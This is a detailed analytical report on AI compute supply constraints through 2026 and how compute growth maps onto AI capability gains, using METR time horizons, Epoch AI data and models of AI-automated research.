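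Companies can also build several sites at once. By early June 2026 Amazon was running about 690,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at New Carlisle, 210,000 at its Madison site and 170,000 at Ridgeland, according to Epoch AI. Large sites also open building by building, so the first chips work while construction continues. New Carlisle grew this way from 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026. Customer traffic and experiments are easy to divide among separate sites, but the largest training runs benefit more from having many chips in one place.

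### Where extra money mostly raises prices

Cloud companies can hire more electricians, but they cannot install more memory than manufacturers produce. The four chip designers' spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Microsoft then expected capital spending of $190 billion for its financial year, of which about $25 billion, or 13%, reflected higher component prices rather than extra equipment. Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion, also citing component prices.

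Renting existing chips is an even clearer case. A lab that outbids others gets a larger share of world compute without adding to the total. When GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, the higher price determined who got to use the existing chips but didn't create any new ones in the short run.

Higher prices eventually bring more supply. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Memory buyers are trying to get the same result by paying in advance. Some have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix, as well as the lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the circuits. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, so money spent on memory lines in 2026 will produce chips around 2028.

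Advanced logic has been the easiest component to buy more of. AI chips from the four designers used only about 12% of the world's output in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A chip designer could therefore get more by outbidding a phone maker, without waiting for a new factory. Designers will have less capacity to bid away from other buyers as Nvidia moves its Rubin chips to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of the most advanced capacity.

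### What is scarce at the end of 2026

| Constraint | When it became tight | When it may ease |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | late 2024 | eased during 2025, but could remain a bottleneck through 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | early 2025 | after 2027 |
| Advanced logic | likely over the next few years | depends on new factories |
| Rented data-centre capacity | deliveries slipped in the third quarter of 2026 | Microsoft expects some of them in the first half of 2027 |
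| Power at a single location | varies by place | varies by place |

The 2028 date for packaging comes from a trade-press summary, I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore*, and is a possibility, not a forecast. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

Microsoft reported in October that it had spent $45.2 billion between July and September, less than the $50 billion it had expected, because some companies that rent GPUs to it delivered late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of its suppliers, fell about 5% in after-hours trading. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the $4.8 billion shortfall equals about an eighth of a gigawatt. The delay is modest for Microsoft but more worrying for the smaller cloud companies, which depend on borrowed money and cannot earn rent until they deliver.

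The supply of power limits where companies can build data centres more than whether they can build them. Data centres drawing 30 gigawatts would need about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. China and the United States can supply that power more easily. Companies building in the United States favour states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation.

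Local opposition could narrow the choice further. Critics blame data centres for straining the grid and raising household electricity bills. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, opposes restrictions that single out data centres and wants grid operators to study and approve all projects faster. Faster approval would help, but large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

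Better chips let a site do more computing with the same power each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found the same rate by comparing individual chips.

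### The lead-time argument

In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an Epoch AI essay that compute growth would soon slow because each larger step takes longer to build. They assumed that investors would scale up in roughly tenfold steps and check the returns on each before starting the next. They measured lead time from planning a new AI model to releasing it. Larger projects run into constraints that smaller ones can ignore:

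| What limits the project | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Constructing a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

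Lead time rises by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale, so investors wait longer to see whether one step paid off and start the next one later. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

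The five-year delay is the weakest part of the calculation. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so adding one year per increase would move the date only to about 2032. The date reaches 2035 only if the delays accumulate, with each round of investment waiting for the one before. Edelman and Ho only outline how the delays would accumulate.

Edelman and Ho limited the claim to a lab's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because labs could give them a larger share of the chips. After that, they expected labs to run fewer or smaller experiments, training runs to grow more slowly, and AI progress to slow.

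They also gave several reasons why the effect might be smaller:

- Investors may not need to wait for a finished product if tests of new models become better at predicting economic value.
- Companies can shorten lead times, as xAI did with Colossus, or apply for permits before they have the money.
- Very large spending up front, with enough political will behind it, might compress the schedule further, for example in an "AI Manhattan Project".
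- Robots and AI systems might eventually speed up design and construction, though Edelman and Ho call this very speculative.

They admitted there is little evidence on how much time extra money saves. They also thought lead times might grow by only four months, rather than eight, for each tenfold increase, although the rest of the essay uses a full year. Even so, they did not expect companies to shorten lead times enough to avoid a slowdown.

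### What companies have built since

The largest sites have kept growing as fast as before. Epoch AI's record for computing capacity at a single site runs as follows:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
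| January 2028, forecast | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

That is a fivefold rise in about fourteen months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered an earlier period, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, according to a summary from Human Progress. Single sites have grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The two datasets differ, but neither shows growth slowing as sites get bigger.

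Hyperscalers also spent about as much as projected, with capex of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 compared with Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold trend in the essay.

Edelman and Ho's estimate of how long data centres take has proved more accurate than their projection. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years, within the range they gave. Growth continued anyway because companies did not wait for returns before starting the next step. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2 begin on 28 February 2025, eleven days after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion appears in the data before Prometheus, though it will open much later and hold several times as many chips. Overlapping projects removes much of the delay that the essay predicted, but it is risky because a company commits to the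 second site before it knows whether the first will earn a return.

The essay also put Hyperion too late, in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now forecasts January 2028. The essay's starting figure for OpenAI looks low too. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, though the essay's figure may cover less than whole data centres. Starting from $72 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would pass a trillion dollars in early 2029, before allowing for lead times.

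None of this refutes the argument yet, because most sites that opened in 2026 began before the essay appeared. A slowdown would show up mainly in 2027 and 2028, and the forecasts show a possible small one. If the record kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would hold about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Hyperion is forecast to hold 3.7 million by then, which is only three or four months behind the trend. A site built as fast as Colossus could close that gap even if it isn't on any list today.

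Chip supply is the better reason to expect a slowdown. At $38 billion a gigawatt, a trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 26 gigawatts and need about $630 billion of servers and networking, more than three times what the world spent on AI chips in 2025. Outbidding phone makers and upgrading existing factories could supply part of that hardware. Much of the rest would need new factories, and a factory that a chipmaker decides to build now would open around 2031.

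## How more compute leads to earlier capabilities

If growth in compute slows after 2027, advanced AI will be delayed only to the extent that capability depends on compute. Estimating that dependence requires measuring both. The most widely used measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

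### How METR measures the time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, it defines the length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and works through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

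The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of about that length, but its results varied by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a computer can check the answers and they require no prior knowledge of the project.

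METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

### From compute to time horizon in four steps

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a mathematical model that links this trend to compute. It uses these symbols:

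| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | time horizon at 50% success, in minutes |
| C | training compute, in FLOP |
| E | experiment compute, in FLOP |
| A | algorithmic efficiency, a multiplier on how far each FLOP of training goes |
| γ | percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, with methods unchanged |
| λ | how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up the discovery of better methods |
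| β | how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better |

**Step 1.** The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so better methods and more chips are interchangeable.

**Step 2.** Methods improve at a rate that depends on experiments:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

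Here k is a constant. Economists use the same form to describe how research produces ideas. Leaving researchers out of the equation amounts to assuming that labs always have enough people (or AI systems) to think of experiments, but too few chips to run them all.

**Step 3.** Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate stays steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so

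growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If methods get ahead of experiments, A^β rises faster than E^λ and progress slows until experiments catch up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while compute is growing this fast.

**Step 4.** By step 1, the horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, they grow at the same rate, and the result is

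growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so eightfold growth is one and a half times as fast as fourfold growth. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been steady too, which means F is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and, drawing on separate work, take λ ÷ β at OpenAI to be about 0.95. With these values, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grew 3.8-fold a year, the horizon would double every seven months, which is close to the observed rate.

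The assumption about people has little effect on the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to step 2, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year as at OpenAI, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version still has only human researchers, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems could do the research and speed up progress without more chips.

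### From one hour to one month

Suppose that today's best model has a one-hour horizon and the target is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. The horizon has to double 7.4 times. At seven months per doubling, with R&D compute growing fourfold a year, that takes about 52 months and ends with roughly 390 times today's compute. If compute grew eightfold a year, the horizon would double every 4.7 months and reach a month in about 34 months. The lab would need the same 390-fold increase but would reach it about 17 months sooner.

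| Growth of R&D compute | Horizon doubles every | One hour to one month takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× a year | 29 months | 213 months |
| 2.5× a year | 10.6 months | 78 months |
| 4× a year | 7 months | 52 months |
| 4× a year, plus one doubling at the start | 7 months | 46 months |
| 8× a year | 4.7 months | 34 months |

A one-time doubling of compute saves six months in total. The 2.5-fold row is roughly the growth leading labs could expect if their share of the world's chips stopped rising. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that better chips alone would raise compute 1.4-fold a year once spending on training systems levels off. It calculates that repeating the 2,000-fold scale-up of 2022 to 2028 at that rate would take until about 2050.

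Eightfold yearly growth would be hard to sustain, since it is about twice the multiple that OpenAI reached in the boom of 2024 and 2025. It would also speed up progress slightly less if progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year and the weights that Whitfill and colleagues use, the same progress takes about 36 months instead of 34.

### What Llama and Qwen show

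Two steady trends cannot establish that one causes the other, because staff, revenue and much else in AI also grew steadily over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one part of the model separately. If F is a power law, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family of AI models built with the same methods, and every line should have the same slope.

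The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A fit with one shared slope, and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points. The line fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains levelled off at the top of that range.

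Part of the levelling off probably comes from how Meta trained Llama. It trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions on the same text, whereas frontier labs have probably tended to increase data along with model size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have predicted text equally well, given the best balance of model size and data, the R² rose to 0.949.

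This is decent evidence for step 1 but none for step 2, because it compares models built with the same methods and so cannot show what leads to better methods. It also comes from only two model families, both far behind the 2026 frontier, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. They calculate from METR's trend that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, in line with earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

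### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to the spending through 2030 that OpenAI projected in 2025. They assumed chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate, and compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these projections, compute growth follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

Under that projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay grows to seven years because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow years. A one-week horizon at 50% success needs fewer doublings, so the slowdown delays it by only two years.

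If the levelling off at the top of the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays get longer. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in which each extra unit of compute adds less than the last. It fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and under it the delay to a one-week horizon is seven years instead of two.

Slower growth in compute might take a while to slow AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress responds to compute at once, but a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* disagreed because labs take time to learn how to run much larger training runs and can find better uses for the chips they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he expected progress to be obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. He guessed that a complete freeze in compute and hiring would take two to three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress. In the model, this would take about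 nine months if λ is 1 and 18 months if λ is 0.5.

The larger problem is that the forecast starts from a trend that has already changed. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 6.2 doublings short of a month. If each doubling takes seven months, the horizon will reach a month in early 2029, but if each takes four, it will do so in September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

### Progress since 2024 has outrun compute

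The horizon began to double faster in 2024, and successive estimates have shortened the doubling time:

| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | METR's original paper |
| 2024 | about 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | *METR Time Horizons* |
| 2025 only | about 3 months | *METR Time Horizons* |

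The middle rows come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last two rows come from *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later, larger set of tasks.

Under the proportionality rule, R&D compute must grow 11-fold a year for a four-month doubling time and 25-fold for a three-month one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year and its computing power, helped by better chips, about fourfold. So either a given increase in compute now produces much more progress than it used to, something other than compute has been speeding up progress, or the measured speed-up is larger than the real one.

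METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's pace roughly doubled. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take that judgement largely on trust.

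Two other accounts give compute a larger role. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump to Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. These claims conflict with METR's less than they seem to, because METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute, but experiments, staff and running research agents also cost money.

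### Reinforcement learning started from a small base

Labs began to use far more reinforcement learning in 2024, training AI models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A method that starts with a tiny share of compute can grow fast without labs buying more chips. Suppose a training run spends 100 units of compute on learning from text (pretraining) and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by 9%, and a second tenfold increase raises it by another 82%. A third would require 5.5 times as much compute as the whole previous run.

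OpenAI's figures fit this account. The company published a graph of how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, and according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

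Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and step-by-step reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data don't show how much each contributed. A fourth index that Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. ryan_greenblatt noted in August 2025 that big increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps.

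If this explanation is right, capex contributed less to the progress of 2024 and 2025 than the timing suggests, because labs got much of the gain by using existing chips differently. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equal to about two extra years of progress at the old rate. It expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget. Further gains would then need more chips, so an extra dollar of capex would bring capabilities forward by more than it did in 2025.

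That slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026. OpenAI's pretraining measure has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large jump by GPT-6.2. Labs may have moved from one source of fast gains to another, and METR suspects that AI is now one of those sources. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

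### Moving chips into research

The proportionality rule applies to R&D compute, which can grow faster than a lab's total compute while the lab shifts chips from serving customers to R&D. Anthropic did this in the year to the first half of 2026, when its R&D spending rose 4.9-fold and its total compute spending rose 3.8-fold. The rule gives a doubling time of about six months if a dollar bought as much compute in both years, or about five if it bought 30% more. Rising GPU rents make six months more likely, but both estimates are longer than the measured three to four months.

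Giving R&D a larger share of compute is also a one-time gain. In the worked example, Anthropic's shift towards R&D saves about two months, and giving R&D all the remaining compute would save less than three more.

Labs can also change how they divide R&D compute between experiments and final training runs. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its R&D spending in 2024. Raising that to a fifth would double the compute for final runs and cut compute for experiments by 11%. Based on the estimates above, this would bring later milestones forward by about two and a half months, as a one-time gain. A lab can make any of these changes without more capex, but the gains from them are limited.

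### What the tests miss

Some of the speed-up may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so the effect could exaggerate progress in those years. It cannot explain the fast doublings of 2025, when the best models were already past that range.

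The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems robust to how METR times people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

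Since May 2026, METR has warned that its set of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but AI models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

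Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own numbers look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths without help:

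| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Extrapolating beyond these two brackets suggests about two doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is close to the pace METR has measured recently. This is rough, because OpenAI estimates the human times itself and researchers may give agents different kinds of work as they improve.

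Progress on real research tasks may be as fast as on METR's tests, but only where a user can tolerate frequent failure. If so, more compute brings forward AI that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks by more than it brings forward AI that can do the same work unsupervised. Success rates also vary between research tasks. OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them.

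### Running out of text

The proportionality rule assumes that labs can keep turning extra compute into better training. But pretraining also needs text. In efficient training, the model's size and its data grow in proportion, so the text required rises with the square root of compute. Four times the compute needs twice the text.

Mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only a small part of the network for each token, need more training data. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training such a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the scale that a big 2026 site allows, would ideally take 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets disclosed by developers held about 40 trillion. Experiments on small datasets suggest that repeating text up to five times works almost as well as new text, which would extend 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion. A 2028 or 2029 model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP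 would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with 100 trillion tokens would mean repeating them 14 times, and repetition helps much less at that point.

The levelling off in the Llama 3.1 family is a small example of what happens when compute grows but the amount of text does not. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* debated whether extra text would help much, since labs presumably use their best material first. One replied that new text still helps because a larger collection contains more examples of rare things.

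Labs have other uses for the compute, including video and reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) expressed doubt that reinforcement learning did much more than bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. In one experiment, the model without this training had overtaken the version with it when both got enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. Progress since then, much of it with little change in pretraining, makes a low limit on reinforcement learning hard to believe, but it does not show how much further the method can go.

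There was no sign of a data limit in late 2026. METR saw no evidence that data, compute or methods would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months, although it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a text shortage that would become severe in 2028 and 2029, about when chip supply and finance might also slow the growth of compute.

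### Why longer training runs do not help much

A lab that cannot get more chips can train for longer on the ones it has. Doubling a run from 100 to 200 days doubles its training compute, but the model comes out 100 days later, and the lab forgoes the better methods and additional chips that would have arrived in that time. With compute growing fourfold a year and the estimates for λ ÷ β above, effective compute (A × C) grows about 15-fold a year. In 100 days it grows by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the gain from doubling the run.

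Under these assumptions, the best length for a training run is about 135 days, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, waiting would be less of a disadvantage and the best length would rise to about 200 days. Moving from a 135-day run to a 200-day run would then gain the lab only about two weeks.

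## Whether compute speeds AI research done by AI

The proportionality rule rests on the assumption that labs always have enough researchers and lack only the chips for experiments. But an AI agent that writes code, plans experiments and reads the results also runs on chips. If agents can do researchers' work, buying chips adds research labor as well as capacity for experiments.

Much of the strategic view rests on this possibility. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's argument that AI will eventually help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whether he is right depends partly on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

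### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory factories ship from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's best models. An agent here is one continuous session of a model, such as those behind Claude Code. Because agents can run through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

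Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate a range for how many AI agents could run. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they start from projected memory shipments and work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

The number of agents per chip is hard to estimate because an agent on a long task must keep everything it has read and written in memory. Epoch AI's inference index assumes 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new tokens per request. On that index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, and Nvidia's upcoming VR200 has about 2.2 times that of the GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only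 about half the predicted throughput.

The choice of model matters even more. On the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many. Construction delays could also keep some of the chips out of use well after 2027.

No lab will have all these chips. Even OpenAI had under a tenth of the AI computing capacity that sellers had delivered by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A lab that got a tenth of the chips shipped through 2027 and used a tenth of its share for research agents could run 330,000 to 1.7 million agents. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue per employee at roughly $14 million in the spring of 2026. With total annualised revenue of $30 billion, that implies a staff in the low thousands, so even 330,000 agents would be more than a hundred for each employee.

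Using those agents for research could mean giving up a lot of revenue. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute, serving customers at current prices, would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. At that rate, the 1% of the world's chips in this example could earn $130 to $265 billion a year. Prices would probably fall long before anyone sold that much, and Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with supply.

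An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, expected a leading company to use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That number of copies is within the range above, but its assumptions about the agents' speed and ability were much bolder. The assumption about ability is the more doubtful of the two. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

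Weak spots like these can slow a whole project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share shrinks slowly, the extra research per chip speeds up progress less. For example, if people must still do a fifth of the work at their current speed, agents that finish the rest instantly make the project at most five times faster.

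### Tenfold labour on the same chips

Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function to describe how well one input can replace another. Let K be experiment compute, L research labour by people and agents, and F the resulting research effort:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much each input counts, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The function is called "constant elasticity" because σ stays the same whatever the mix of compute and researchers.

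When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab short of one can make do with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. Extra labour still helps, but fixed compute limits how much research a lab can do, however much labour it adds.

A lab with K = 1, L = 1 and α = 0.5 has a research effort of 1. Suppose its labour grows tenfold but it gets no new chips. With easy substitution (σ = 2, ρ = 0.5), the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × √10 = 2.08, and squaring it gives 4.3 times the original effort. With poor substitution (σ = 0.5, ρ = −1), the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55, and its inverse gives only 1.8 times the original effort.

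| σ | ρ | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3× | 266× | none |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

The values in the three middle rows are similar at ten times the labour but differ widely at a thousand times. So a lab that measures a modest speed-up today learns little about how large the speed-up can become.

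### How progress could feed itself

Whitfill and Wu use this function to work out when AI research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose an AI can do a researcher's whole job and needs c units of compute to run. A lab with K units of inference compute and algorithms of efficiency A can run A × K ÷ c copies. When the copies find better algorithms, A rises and the same chips can run more copies, which look for further improvements. If each round takes less time than the one before, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without new hardware.

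Ideas also get harder to find as methods improve, which slows the loop. If compute and labour are substitutes, the loop accelerates when the returns to research effort outweigh this growing difficulty, meaning λ ÷ β is above 1 in the notation of the proportionality rule. Whitfill and colleagues used a value of 0.95 for OpenAI, just below 1, but it measures the response to experiment compute, not to research effort as a whole.

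If compute and research labor are complements, extra copies of AI researchers raise research effort only up to a limit. The loop of AI improving AI then accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so the dispute is largely about how easily research labor can substitute for compute (σ).

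### Can thought replace large experiments?

Sceptics argue that machine learning researchers can't work out from first principles which training method is best, so they have to run experiments, which need chips. Better planning would reduce wasted compute, but once planning is about as good as it can be, more planners add little, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and argued that a value this low would stop a software explosion before it improved efficiency tenfold. Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He calculates that σ = 0.7 would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed. Estimates for the wider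 economy imply caps between 2 and 100 times.

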